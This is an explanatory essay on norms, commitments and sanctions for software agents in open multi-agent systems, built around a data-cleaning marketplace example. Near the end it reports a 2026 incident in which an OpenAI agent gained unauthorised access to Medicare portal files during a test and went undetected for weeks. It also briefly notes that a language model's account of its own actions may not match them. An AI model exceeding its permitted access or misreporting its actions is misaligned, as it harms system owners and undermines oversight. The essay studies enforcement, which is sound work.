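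At half past eleven on Monday, B can tell A that three o'clock will do, and then there is nothing to sanction. B cannot excuse the sale of the data, because B is not the creditor of that duty. The literature uses conflicting terms for waivers. Singh calls a waiver by the creditor a *release* and uses *cancel* only for an act by the debtor, whereas *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2008) uses "cancel" for an act that only the creditor may perform.

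Fornara and Colombetti also assume that agents cannot create norms while the system runs, though they can create commitments by making promises or giving orders. The designer must therefore fix the sanction for a norm in advance, without knowing who will fill the role. A and B can fit the sanction for their commitment to the job. If B has a mailing going out at one o'clock, it can ask for a larger refund than a client who won't open the file until Friday. They can also agree on what counts as late. Lopes Cardoso, in a doctoral thesis on electronic contracting, gives contractual obligations flexible time windows, so that agents can reason about a missed deadline as a violation of timing. On such terms, B could still accept the file at three and claim compensation for the delay.

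Fornara and Colombetti list several purposes for sanctions: to deter agents, to compensate the institution or other agents, to protect the system by excluding offenders, and to recover from an undesirable state. A refund compensates B for the delay. For the leak, deterrence and exclusion matter more. Sanctions for breaking a norm can also repair damage. In the ocean project that Singh describes, the organisation may require a member who breaks its terms to replace an instrument or issue a public retraction. Sanctions for breaking a commitment can also deter, as when A and B agree on a penalty well above B's loss to discourage A from being late.

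Several parties may respond to one breach, each within its own powers. In Singh's examples from the ocean project, an instrument's owner can give a poor rating to a borrower who tampers with the firmware, and a dataset's curator can complain to the organisation about a reader who publishes the data. The organisation decides whether to eject the reader. Likewise, B can rate A poorly for either breach but cannot suspend A from the market.

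### How a norm generates commitments

Fornara and Colombetti handle both kinds of duty with one mechanism. Designers write norms for roles before the system opens, and the running system converts each norm into commitments between particular agents. Each norm specifies the debtor and creditor roles, the required or forbidden action with its time interval, and the event and conditions that activate the norm. It also specifies two kinds of sanction. An *active sanction* is an act that the violator must perform to extinguish its violation, such as paying a fine. A *passive sanction* is an act that others gain the authority to perform against the violator, such as lowering its reputation. This authority is close to the institutional power described earlier, because it makes the act count.

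B activates the data norm by releasing its file. An automatic rule then creates a commitment for every agent in the debtor role, so the designer would have to define that role narrowly, as the seller to whom a client has released the file. If an agent violates its commitment, another automatic rule grants the authority described in the passive sanctions.

A promise needs no norm to enter this system, because A's message to B creates the commitment directly. The record for Monday's job, put into plain words, might be:

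```
state        pending
debtor       A
creditor     B
content      A returns the cleaned file between 9:00 and 12:00
a-sanctions  A refunds 30 euros to B by 18:00
p-sanctions  B may lower A's rating
source       A's promise
```

The last line allows whoever handles a violation to trace the commitment to a promise or to a norm. Apart from that line, the system treats the two alike, and both pass through the same states:

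| State | A's promise to return the file | A's duty not to pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | A has accepted the job and still has time | A holds the file and has not passed it on |
| Fulfilled | A returns the file by noon | the period of the ban ends without a recorded breach |
| Violated | noon passes without the file | A sells the file |
| Extinguished | A pays the refund by six | A pays its fine in time |
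| Irrecoverable | six o'clock passes without the refund | the time for paying the fine runs out |

A separate state covers commitments that the creditor cancels. Paying the refund does not turn the late delivery into a fulfilled promise. The state becomes *extinguished*, so the record still distinguishes a seller that paid for being late from one that was on time. (The state diagram in the paper labels the step to *irrecoverable* with the passive sanction. This looks like a slip, since the text makes that step depend on the active one.)

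In the table for the data norm, the ban has an end date because the model gives every required or forbidden action a time interval. A ban with no end date could be broken but never fulfilled. To check a prohibition, the system must also treat any act missing from its records as not having happened, so if A sells the data and nobody records the sale, the system will eventually list A's duty as fulfilled. *Extinguished* does not mean that the harm is over, since A's fine does not bring the data back.

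### The Dutch auction

In a Dutch auction, the auctioneer starts at a high price and lowers it until somebody accepts. If the auctioneer stops announcing prices, the sale stalls. Fornara and Colombetti therefore use a norm that obliges the auctioneer to announce a new price, lower by κ, within λ seconds if nobody has accepted the last price after δ seconds.

Suppose the price is 100 euros, δ is ten seconds, λ is two seconds and κ is 5 euros. After ten seconds without an offer, the norm creates a pending commitment from the auctioneer to the auction house to announce 95 euros. If the auctioneer does so within two seconds, it fulfills the commitment, and another ten seconds without an offer creates a new one. An auctioneer that lowers the price nine times and then stops therefore has nine fulfilled commitments and one violated commitment, all from the same norm.

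If the auctioneer lets the two seconds pass, the passive sanctions authorize the software that runs the auction to announce 95 euros itself and to lower the auctioneer's public reputation. The active sanction is a fine, which the auctioneer must pay within a further h seconds to extinguish the violation.

In this example, a passive sanction repairs the damage by restarting the sale, while the active sanction, a fine, is mainly meant to deter the auctioneer from stopping again. The notation names the software system as the fine's recipient, so the fine compensates neither the auction house, which is the creditor, nor the bidders who were kept waiting.

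### What happens if nobody applies the sanction?

Suppose A pays the refund by six on Monday, but B never lowers A's rating. The violation is still extinguished, because in Fornara and Colombetti's model a passive sanction like this one doesn't affect the state of the commitment, whether or not anyone carries it out. Their reason is that the violator cannot be responsible for other agents' failure to do what they have the authority to do. If the state depended on B, A could pay everything it owed and remain in violation because B was busy or was delaying to get a discount.

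The same separation stops A from benefiting when the operator fails to act. If the operator doesn't suspend A for selling the file, the violation still stands. If A has also failed to pay its fine in time, the state is irrecoverable, whatever the operator does.

As in Singh's scheme, a designer who wants to oblige the operator to act has to add a separate norm. Fornara and Colombetti take the form of this norm from earlier work by López y López and colleagues. A's violation activates the norm, which then requires the operator to apply the sanction. An operator that does nothing violates its own duty, while A's commitment stays in the state that A's conduct put it in. Somebody would have to enforce the operator's duty too, and the designer has to decide where this chain stops.

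For sanctions that have to happen, Fornara and Colombetti make the system the enforcer. They call it a *heteronomous* agent, meaning that it makes no decisions of its own and only follows the specification. This is why bidders in the auction can count on hearing the next price. The marketplace could suspend A's account in the same way, but it could not retrieve the file from the broker this way, because the system can guarantee only acts it can perform itself.

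### Sanctions that come with the promise

Systems of agents that make commitments to one another long relied on the assumption that agents would keep them. Pasquier, Flores and Chaib-draa set out to remove that assumption in *Modelling Flexible Social Commitments and Their Enforcement* (2005). Their model attaches sanctions to the commitment, and enforcing those sanctions is the social control that gets agents to comply. A follow-up, *An ontology of social control tools* (2006), adds that such a mechanism also needs a philosophy of punishment, meaning that its designers have to decide what the penalties are for.

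In the marketplace, a sanction attached to the commitment would be part of A's offer. A would promise to deliver the file by noon or refund 30 euros, and B could compare that with a rival's offer of the same deadline and a 5-euro refund. The larger refund costs little to a seller that is rarely late, so it is also some evidence of how punctual A expects to be. A new seller with no ratings could offer a large refund to win a first client.

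This approach works less well for duties that protect third parties. A and B could agree on a penalty of one euro for leaking B's file, perhaps in return for a cheaper job, and the people named in the file would have no say. The operator therefore has a reason to set that penalty itself and not let sellers and clients bargain it down.

### Are norms and commitments two different things?

Researchers disagree about whether norms and commitments are separate concepts. In 1999 Singh argued that commitments could account for both. He writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), in which debtor x owes creditor y the condition p within a group G, which settles disputes. A's promise is C(A, B, market, the file is back by noon). He treats what an agent *ought* to do as a commitment that has the group as its creditor and that the agent cannot cancel. The data ban on A is therefore C(A, market, market, A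 does not pass on the file).

On this account, norms are *metacommitments*, commitments about other commitments. The market's norm is that anyone who becomes a seller commits to obeying the ban. A general policy is not a norm if the agent has not committed to anyone to keep following it. For example, an agent may privately decide to grant every request it receives. It is then committed to doing each thing it has agreed to do, but not to granting future requests.

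This reduction gives every duty a creditor, so somebody can always complain or grant a release. Its weakness in an open system is that Singh's definition of "ought" applies to an agent only while it belongs to the group, so the ban would end when A closed its account. Singh's later scheme avoids this problem.

That later scheme reverses the relation by making commitments and sanctions two of five types of norm. A sanction can create further norms. For example, Singh explains that it may give the violator a new commitment to pay a penalty and also cancel the violator's authorisation to use the organisation's instruments. This is much like combining an active and a passive sanction, except that Fornara and Colombetti store both with the commitment, while Singh writes the sanction as a separate norm.

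*Commitments and Interaction Norms in Organisations* (Dastani, van der Torre and Yorke-Smith, 2016) also defines commitments in terms of norms, because systems differ on how a commitment's life cycle should work. If A delivers exactly at noon, some systems would count that as on time and others as late. The paper writes each version of the life cycle as an explicit set of norms, which the organisation then monitors and enforces. B's complaint about a late file would then rest partly on the market's rules, since those rules determine what A's promise required.

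There is also a case for keeping norms and commitments apart. Cristiano Castelfranchi's 1995 account, which Singh discusses, set stricter conditions for a commitment: the creditor must want the result, both parties must know this, and the debtor must be committed to not opposing the creditor's complaints if it backs out. A norm need not involve such shared knowledge, since it can bind a seller that has never read it. Singh replies that the conditions are too strict even for promises. He argues that if he offers a student a research position by letter, he is committed once he mails it, although the student does not yet know. He would let each group decide whether a debtor in default must accept complaints without objecting.

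A designer could express both of A's breaches in any of these schemes. The distinction still matters in practice because software that stores every duty in one format lets whoever is listed as a duty's creditor waive it. If an operator reused its template for promises to record the ban on selling data, with the client B as creditor, B could excuse the sale of other people's data.

### Does payment settle a breach or license it?

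An agent pays a price for doing something permitted and suffers a sanction for doing something forbidden. If A pays B 30 euros because A's file is three hours late, the payment could be either one, but A may plan to be late again only if it is a price.

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) compares how prices and sanctions affect behaviour. According to a summary by Living Economics, a teaching site, a sanction, unlike a price, makes a person's costs jump when they enter the forbidden zone. If A owes 10 euros for each hour of delay, its costs rise gradually from noon. If A owes 100 euros for any delay, its costs jump at one minute past noon, and it then has no financial reason to hurry.

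According to the summary, prices are particularly efficient when the costs of complying and the benefits of not complying differ substantially among actors. Suppose that at eleven another client offers A an extra 80 euros for an urgent job. Taking it would make B's file three hours late, which would cost B 30 euros. With a charge of 10 euros an hour, A takes the job, pays B 30 euros and keeps 50, and B is no worse off. With a fine of 100 euros, A would have turned the job down. The arrangement works only if the charge covers B's loss, which is a good reason to let B negotiate the charge.

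Pricing a leak is much harder, because nobody can say in advance how much it will harm the people in B's file. But an agent may still treat the sanction as a price by multiplying the penalty by the chance of being caught. If the broker offers 2,000 euros, the fine is 10,000 and the operator catches one sale in ten, the expected fine is 1,000 euros, so the agent can expect to gain 1,000 euros by selling. The Living Economics summary treats this as a fairly minor problem, on the ground that most people obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction. An operator can't assume that a program of unknown design will tend to do the same.

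People do not always respond to a small fine as intended. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied parents who collected their children late from private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of the ten centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for a delay of more than ten minutes, and the other four served as controls. According to the 1998 draft of the study, the researchers counted late parents for four weeks without any fine, and the fine was then in force for twelve weeks. The number of late parents rose significantly, and it did not fall when the centres removed the fine.

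A popular explanation, summarised by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), is that the fine turned the extra care into a commodity and crowded out the parents' sense that they should be on time. According to Living Economics, the fine resembled a price because the centres added it to the monthly bill, it was the same however late the parent came, and hardly anyone knew who had paid it. The fine did make costs jump at the ten-minute mark, as a sanction should, so a jump is evidently not enough if it is small and carries no disgrace.

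Gneezy and Rustichini emphasise an explanation based on information. The contract between parents and centres was incomplete, and the fine may have changed what parents believed about it. For instance, a parent who had feared losing their child's place might conclude from a fine of 10 shekels that nothing worse would happen. This explanation applies to the marketplace more easily than one based on guilt, because A's owner can also read a schedule of fines as a guide to what the operator will tolerate. It would also help explain why removing the fine did not restore the old behaviour, since parents would still remember what they had learned. The study covers only one small fine and human parents in ten centres, so it does not show that large fines fail or how software agents would respond.

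An operator can write the terms to make it clearer whether a payment cancels a commitment or penalizes a violation. In the 1999 scheme, a group can set a policy on when a debtor may cancel a commitment, from never to whenever it likes. For example, the policy could let A cancel its noon deadline by paying B 30 euros. If A does this, it has broken no promise, and B has no grounds for a poor rating. If the terms instead require delivery by noon and impose a 30-euro refund for lateness, the same payment follows a violation, which stays on A's record.

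For the data norm, the operator should offer no such option, and paying the fine should not end the matter. Fornara and Colombetti's model allows this, because a violation authorizes others to apply the passive sanctions whether or not the violator later pays. The only rule given for withdrawing that authority takes effect once someone has used it. The operator could therefore suspend A even after A had paid its fine in full. Without the suspension, a seller could treat the fine as a fee and keep selling client data.

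## What kinds of sanction are there, and how is one chosen?

If seller A sells client data, a fine takes money from A's owner, while a suspension keeps A away from new clients' files. A rich owner may ignore the fine, but the suspension works even on a seller that doesn't respond to losses. An operator therefore has to decide what a sanction should achieve before deciding how severe to make it. *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) draws on law, sociology, psychology and computer science to sort sanctions along six dimensions.

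*Purpose* is the sanction's intended effect. Punishment and reward change an agent's incentives, while the other purposes affect what it can do. *Incapacitation* makes violations impossible for a limited time, *guidance* tells the agent how to comply, and *enablement* gives it more opportunity to comply, such as longer trading hours after a good year. *Issuer* separates formal sanctions, which come from a recognised authority or a contract, from informal ones. *Polarity* is positive for rewards and negative for penalties.

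The remaining dimensions depend on who takes part. If B warns other clients about A, then B is the sender of the sanction, the other clients are its receivers, and A is its target. *Locus* is self-directed if the sender and the receiver are the same agent, and other-directed otherwise. *Mode* is direct if the sanction affects the target immediately, and indirect if it works through someone's later decisions. *Discernability* is whether the target is certain to notice the sanction.

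Nardin and colleagues apply the scheme to an invented electricity market, where a regulator fines an energy provider and bars a broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days, customers speak badly of the broker, and two neighbours lose trust in a third. The same responses in the data-cleaning market come out like this:

| Dimension | Fine | 30-day suspension | Bad rating | Private loss of trust |
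|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | punishment | incapacitation | punishment | punishment |
| Issuer | formal | formal | informal | informal |
| Locus | other-directed | other-directed | other-directed | self-directed |
| Mode | direct | direct | indirect | indirect |
| Polarity | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| Discernability | noticeable | noticeable | noticeable if posted publicly | unnoticeable |

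Nardin and colleagues classify bad opinions as unnoticeable because the target seldom hears them, but A can read a rating on its own public page. B's private loss of trust in A is self-directed because it changes only B's opinion, even though A is the target.

It is debatable whether losing trust is a sanction. A sanction is meant to promote compliance, but B may lower its trust in A just to protect its next file. Nardin and colleagues cite Chrysanthos Dellarocas, who distinguishes two functions of reputation, deterring bad conduct and telling strangers what to expect. A public rating can do both, but private distrust can deter A only if A expects it. If A loses B's business without knowing why, it has no reason to change. B may still prefer to say nothing, because a seller that doesn't notice a sanction won't retaliate.

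The classification is open to some dispute. Nardin and colleagues treat guilt as unnoticeable in one place but self-blame as noticeable in another. A refund that A and B wrote into their contract counts as formal, although B has no authority over A. By the same reasoning, a bad rating would be formal if the contract provided for it.

### From detection to a change in the rules

Nardin and colleagues describe how enforcers choose among such sanctions by extending a four-stage process that Balke and Villatoro published in 2012. Their version has two records. *De Jure* holds the norms and sanctions as written, and links each norm to its available sanctions. *De Facto* holds the violations enforcers have observed, the sanctions they have applied and the results. Five capabilities use these records, and a designer can put all five in one program or spread them over many agents.

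Suppose A returns B's file at eleven and has an hour to delete its own copy.

1. The *Detector* finds no deletion in the log by noon, checks De Jure for a norm that binds A, and reports a violation.
2. The *Evaluator* looks up the available sanctions, say a warning, a fine of 200 euros and a suspension. De Facto shows that A has missed one deadline in 300 jobs and that sellers usually become punctual after a fine. The Evaluator chooses a sanction, or decides against one.
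3. The *Executor* applies the choice, for example by taking 200 euros from A's deposit.
4. The *Controller* records the fine in De Facto and watches whether A deletes later files on time.
5. The *Legislator* compares the two records and may change De Jure. If half the sellers miss the deadline and enforcers have stopped fining them, it could allow three hours instead of one.

The Executor is separate from the Evaluator because some sanctions require a particular power. A judge can sentence somebody to prison, but the police have to carry out the sentence. Anyone can shun a bad trading partner, so the same agent usually decides on an informal sanction and carries it out.

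Several of these processes may run at once. B has its own Detector and Evaluator, and may respond to A's breach by complaining to the operator. The operator's Detector receives the complaint as a new event, and the operator must determine whether it is justified before considering its own sanction.

The Controller's job is difficult because a sanction can hurt its target without improving anyone's conduct. In the electricity example, Joseph tells others that his neighbour Mary is an unreliable partner. He then checks whether they avoid her and, if they do, rates the sanction as more effective for that kind of fault. But their avoiding Mary doesn't show that she now maintains her equipment.

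### Should an enforcer be able to let a violation go?

Mary, Joseph and a third neighbour, John, had agreed to pool the output of their solar panels while they were on holiday. Their broker paid 5 cents per kilowatt-hour if the group supplied at least 1,000 in a month, and 2 cents otherwise. Mary hadn't followed the manufacturer's advice on servicing, her panel failed, and the group missed the threshold. John and Joseph would each receive $7 for 350 kilowatt-hours instead of $17.50. John has had good experiences with Mary and lets the matter go. Joseph has no experience with her, so he looks at what others usually do in such cases and spreads the word that she is unreliable.

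Nardin and colleagues designed their process to allow both reactions. They criticise earlier systems in which a violation automatically triggered a fixed sanction. In MaNEA, an enforcement architecture from 2013, each norm comes with its own penalties and rewards, and the enforcing agents have to apply them as specified. They can't consider why the violation happened or choose a milder response that would work just as well.

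They also argue that people are used to flexible sanctions, and cite psychological research by Petersen and colleagues on how people punish. In that work, the seriousness of an offence determined how harshly people punished it, but whether they punished at all also depended on the offender's value to them. This can equally be read as a warning about flexible sanctions, since an operator that earns large commissions from A might overlook a breach for which it would suspend a small seller. Newcomers, which an open system always has, would fare worst because they have no record of good conduct to set against a first mistake.

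Automatic sanctions avoid this favouritism. A's owner can work out in advance what a late deletion will cost, every seller pays the same, and nobody gains by pleading with the enforcer or bribing it. Predictability also helps deterrence, because an owner that expects to talk its way out of a fine may give it little weight. But the operator will sometimes punish conduct it should have welcomed, as when A keeps a copy that turns out to be the only one left.

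An operator can get some of the benefits of both by publishing the exceptions in advance. If emergencies are a listed exception, for example, enforcers decide only whether there was an emergency, not whether it counts as an excuse.

### Sanction rules inside the agents

Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, offer a way to write such exceptions. They extend NPL, a normative programming language in which a sanction was just another obligation. In the extended version, NPL(s), sanctions have rules of their own, with their own conditions, and several norms can use the same rule. The duty to delete a file might read:

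```
norm n1: returned(S, F)
   -> obligation(S, true, deleted(F), '60 minutes')
      if unfulfilled: sr1(S) .

sanction-rule sr1(S): not emergency(S)
   -> sanction(S, fine(200)) .

norm n2: sanction(S, fine(X))
   -> obligation(cashier, true, apply_fine(S, X), '10 minutes')
      if unfulfilled: sr2 .

sanction-rule sr2
   -> sanction(cashier, remove_from_system) .
```

`S` stands for any seller and `F` for any file. When a seller returns a file, norm `n1` requires the seller to delete its copy within the hour. This duty stays active only while a specified condition holds, and here the condition is `true`, so it always holds. If the seller doesn't delete the copy in time, it incurs a fine of 200 euros under rule `sr1`, unless it had an emergency. Norm `n2` then gives the cashier, a program that belongs to the operator, ten minutes to collect the fine. A cashier that fails to collect it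 faces removal under `sr2`.

The listing follows an example by Yan and colleagues, in which Alice misses a three-second deadline and Bob has two seconds to fine her. Norm `n2` obliges the enforcer to act, but no norm obliges anyone to remove the cashier. Yan and colleagues assume that the surrounding system can do it. The interpreter only works out which sanctions are due. An agent may then read the result and decide what to do, or the environment may apply the sanction automatically, as with fines for running a red light.

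Yan and colleagues build this interpreter into *belief-desire-intention* agents, which choose plans according to their beliefs and goals. Each enforcing agent has its own De Jure, written in NPL(s), and the interpreter serves as its Detector. When a seller misses a deadline, the interpreter adds this to the agent's beliefs, which can trigger a plan to evaluate the case or apply a sanction. De Facto also consists of beliefs. Designers need not give every agent all five capabilities, and can write different plans for each one.

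This arrangement needs no central enforcer, but two agents with the same rules may reach different results. B's agent knows that B's storage failed, so under `sr1` it issues no fine. If the operator's agent does not know about the failure, it fines A.

Yan and colleagues tried the design on a model of a laboratory bottling plant called myJoghurt. One agent controls a valve, a second runs the filling station, and a third, the plant agent, assigns orders. If the valve agent's record of filling bottles correctly falls below a threshold, the station agent makes it adjust its estimate of the flow. Three consecutive errors trigger a cleaning cycle. After five, the plant agent stops sending orders to that station and asks a human to repair it. The researchers left out the Controller and the Legislator, assumed that every Executor obeys, and had not yet run the system in the real plant. The case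 study shows that the software can express a sanctioning process. But the researchers wrote all the agents themselves, and most of the sanctions look more like maintenance than deterrence, so the study gives little idea of how agents written by others would respond to sanctions.

### Asking for an account first

Rule `sr1` can excuse A only if the enforcer learns about the emergency, and A may be the only party that knows why it kept the file. Cranefield and Oren (2026) argue in *Designing for Accountable Agents* that software agents in open systems should be able to explain their conduct and demand explanations from others. They adopt a three-phase process from research on public administration. The agent first gives an account of what it did. The party that asked for the account then questions the agent and may hear its defence. That party reaches a judgment and chooses a sanction or another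 remedy only after the questioning.

In A's case, the operator would ask why the log shows no deletion by noon. A might reply that it kept the copy because B's storage failed at half past eleven and B didn't restore its data until two. The operator could check this with B, ask why A didn't request an extension, and then decide whether to waive the fine.

An account can also show that the norm is at fault. Cranefield and Oren describe an invented earthquake rescue in which a robot delivers supplies several hours late and wounded people's condition worsens. The human operator asks why. The robot had made way for a casualty rescue and then met an obstacle missing from its map. It hadn't asked for a new aerial survey because a norm allowed this only if the map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. A fine would have punished the robot for obeying the rules. The operator instead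 lowers the limit to one hour and sends a large drone to deliver the supplies.

The operator also orders more frequent mapping and postpones the drones' maintenance to make time for it. A few days later several drones stop working, and a supervisor calls the operator to account for not consulting a technician. A remedy can itself cause harm, so whoever imposes it should be answerable too.

Cranefield and Oren list several remedies besides sanctions: correcting the failure, compensating those it harmed, and changing rules or training so that it doesn't happen again. These can be appropriate even if the agent did nothing wrong. If A followed every rule and a client's data leaked anyway, the operator might require stronger encryption from all sellers without fining A.

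Hearing an account takes time, so it isn't worthwhile for every breach. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a taxi driver who estimates 20 to 30 minutes for a trip to the airport and takes slightly longer. The passenger will probably ignore the delay unless it means missing an expensive flight. For a late file, the operator could impose a small fine automatically and hear A only if A appeals. For a leak, it could suspend A at once to protect other clients and decide on the fine after hearing A's side. The suspension would serve to incapacitate A before anyone has decided whether A deserves punishment.

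Agents must also keep records that they can later use to explain themselves. In the marketplace this conflicts with the duty to delete, so the record should contain times, actions and reasons but none of the client's data. A short script may be unable to explain anything, in which case its owner has to answer for it. A language model can write a convincing account that doesn't match what it did, so the operator should check the account against the log. Cranefield and Oren list judging whether an explanation is sound as an open problem. Their paper is a research agenda, so it gives reasons for asking first but doesn't test how well this works.

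### Graduated and adaptive sanctions

An enforcer that imposes a sanction must also decide how severe it should be. Elinor Ostrom, who helped to devise the Institutional Grammar, studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations. She found that many of these systems used *graduated sanctions*, in which a first or minor offence brought a mild penalty and repeated or more serious offences brought heavier ones. She thought a heavy fine on somebody who broke a rule under unusual pressure could cause resentment and make that person less willing to comply in future.

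The marketplace could give A a warning for its first late deletion, a fine for the second and a suspension for the third. Researchers have since tested this kind of escalating sanction on AI agents. A mild first sanction suits a breach that may come from a bug, because it does little damage if the monitor is wrong and gives the owner a chance to repair the program. If the breach recurs, a mistake becomes a less likely explanation.

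Graduated sanctions, which start with a warning and get heavier with each repeat offence, may work less well in an open market than among the villagers and fishers Ostrom studied, who mostly knew one another and could not easily leave. A seller may be able to close its account after the warning and return under a new name as a first offender. For a breach as grave as selling a client's data, the first sanction should also be heavier than a warning.

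Fines can also depend on how agents across the whole market behave. Lopes Cardoso (2010), in *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting*, describes a scheme he developed with Eugénio Oliveira, in which the fine for a breach rises when too many agents commit it and otherwise slowly falls. He wanted fines to be as low as possible because agents that dislike risk may refuse to sign contracts that carry high fines.

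In the scheme, each duty has its own fine, which starts at zero. After every round, the institution compares the number of violations of that duty with a tolerated number:

```
tolerated = 2hN / (1 + e^(−5x/N)) − hN
```

Here *N* is the number of agents, *x* is the number that faced the duty in that round, and *h*, which was 0.1 in the experiments, sets the level of violation the designer accepts. Suppose there are 1,000 agents and ten of them violate a duty. If ten agents faced it, the tolerated number is about 2.5, so the fine rises by 0.1. If a hundred agents faced it, the tolerated number is about 24.5, so the fine falls by 0.01.

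Lopes Cardoso tested this in 2010 in simulations with 10,000 agents over 1,000 rounds. Fulfilling a duty cost an agent 10 units and brought its partner 12. In populations with mixed attitudes, the fines rose until violations fell to the tolerated level, and then roughly stabilised. The scheme failed when most agents were both selfish and averse to risk. Few agents signed contracts, and those that did broke them. Under the model's formula, a typical agent in that population refused any contract with a fine above about 1.1 units, which was far too low to make it fulfil a duty that cost 10.

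The simulations assumed that the institution detects every violation and can always collect the fine, for instance from a deposit. If sellers learned to hide their breaches, the institution would count fewer violations and lower the fine when it should raise it. The scheme is also unsuitable for leaks, because it treats a certain number of violations as acceptable. It suits late deliveries better, provided the operator fixes the fine for each job when the seller accepts it, so the terms don't change partway through the job. Nardin and colleagues object that the central institution sets and applies the fines without considering the circumstances of individual cases. Hearing appeals would meet part of that objection. The fine needed also depends on how often and how soon the operator detects violations.

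### The message that comes with a sanction

If the operator takes 200 euros from A's deposit without explanation, A's owner may not know which rule A broke, or may mistake the deduction for a service charge. In 2011, Giulia Andrighetto and Daniel Villatoro used an agent-based model to compare punishment that only makes the violator worse off with punishment that also carries a message that a norm exists and others expect agents to respect it. According to Nardin and colleagues, adding the message increased compliance because it showed the violator that the norm mattered to others in the group.

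A model of this kind can show the effect only for agents designed to respond to norms. A script that ignores messages would respond to the two punishments in the same way, though its owner might not. There is some evidence that wording affects people. In a 2014 experiment by Kurz and colleagues, students would lose a £2 payment if they arrived more than 15 minutes late. About 80 per cent came on time when the notice described the loss as a penalty for causing inconvenience, compared with 60 per cent when it described the same loss as compensation for the project's costs. This fits the case of the day-care fine in Haifa, which parents may have treated as a price.

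The operator can include the message with almost no effort. It could send A a notice that names the norm, the file and the missed deadline, explains that the payment is a penalty and does not buy permission to keep data longer, and specifies what A must do next time. The notice should be machine-readable so that A's program can use it, and the owner should get a copy. When a client privately loses trust in A, A receives no such message, so a client that wants A to improve has to tell A what it did wrong.

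## What does late detection do to a sanction?

The *detection delay*, the time between a violation and its discovery, affects how much a sanction achieves and how large it has to be. A notice explaining what A did wrong is most useful while A's owner is still running the program that did it. Three months later, the owner may have replaced the program, spent the proceeds or left the market. A may also have kept breaking the norm, and rival sellers may have noticed that it went unpunished.

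### Where the delay comes from

Some of the delay before a sanction can come from the norm's own deadline. If A has an hour to delete B's file, there is no violation for the operator to find until the hour is up, even if A's owner decided at the start to keep the copy. That hour isn't detection delay, but it still puts more time between the decision and the penalty meant to influence it. A ban on selling the file has no such gap, because A breaks it at the moment of sale.

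Other violations are invisible until their effects appear. If A sells B's customer list to a broker, the market's log may not record the sale. B may suspect a leak only when its customers start getting calls from strangers, and by then several sellers may have handled the list.

Audits add a delay of their own. An operator that can't inspect every seller all the time might inspect each one at the end of every fifth week. A seller that knows the schedule can break the norm just after an audit and has the full five weeks before the next one. The operator could instead audit at random, with a one in five chance each week, so that the average wait is five weeks whenever the seller acts. Random audits are better against sellers that plan their violations, but a fixed schedule is better for catching mistakes, because a bug can appear at any point in the cycle and the fixed schedule finds it after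 three weeks on average.

Once the operator knows that something happened, it still has to establish who did it. Hearing A's side also takes time, since Cranefield and Oren recommend questioning an agent before sanctioning it. Good records shorten this stage. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a site where every post carries a digital signature. The signature identifies the agent that posted and counts as its statement that the post obeys the norms. They assume that whoever finds a bad post can supply evidence that others can check almost instantly. This assumption is reasonable for a copyrighted picture, but a stolen customer list looks the same whichever seller passed it on.

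### The Medicare portal

A 2026 case shows several of these delays one after another. In June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called this possibly the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

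Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament:

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
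| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| 24 September | The government's announcement is in the news | 97 |

(TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the gap between access and notification as 84 days, because it dates the access to 18 June, as it still was in the United States.)

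Nobody seems to have known about the incident for the first 54 days. OpenAI found it only when it went back over what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The portal's own monitors missed it, and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why. OpenAI attributed the next 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026). The email then sat for a day and a half in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and the news took nine days to get from there to the prime minister's office.

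OpenAI is unlikely to suffer a formal sanction. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* (2026) reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. For four weeks the company was the only party that knew, and it had no duty to tell anyone. *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* (2026), an account of a Reuters story by the Czech broadcaster ČT24, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting such incidents was up to them, though they would welcome an obligation to report.

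The government responded on 10 November by announcing plans for new standards, penalties and a regulator. A penalty for late reporting might have shortened the 29 days OpenAI spent checking, but it would have done less to shorten the 54 days before that, when there was nothing yet to report.

### How large must a late sanction be?

The usual way to work out the size of a sanction goes back to a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker, 1974) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motives. As in the earlier calculation about the broker's offer, the expected loss is the chance of being caught, *p*, times the sanction, *S*. To deter a violation worth *g*, *pS*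 must be at least *g*.

Delay adds one more term. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the present value to the agent of one unit that it will gain or lose one period from now. A loss that is *d* periods away then counts for only δ^d of its size, and the condition becomes:

```
p × S × δ^d ≥ g
```

Suppose A can sell B's file for 10 and the operator catches one such sale in four. If the operator detects the sale at once, the sanction S must be 10 / 0.25 = 40 to offset the gain. If it detects the sale five weeks later and the discount factor δ is 0.9 per week, S must be 40 / 0.9^5, or about 68.

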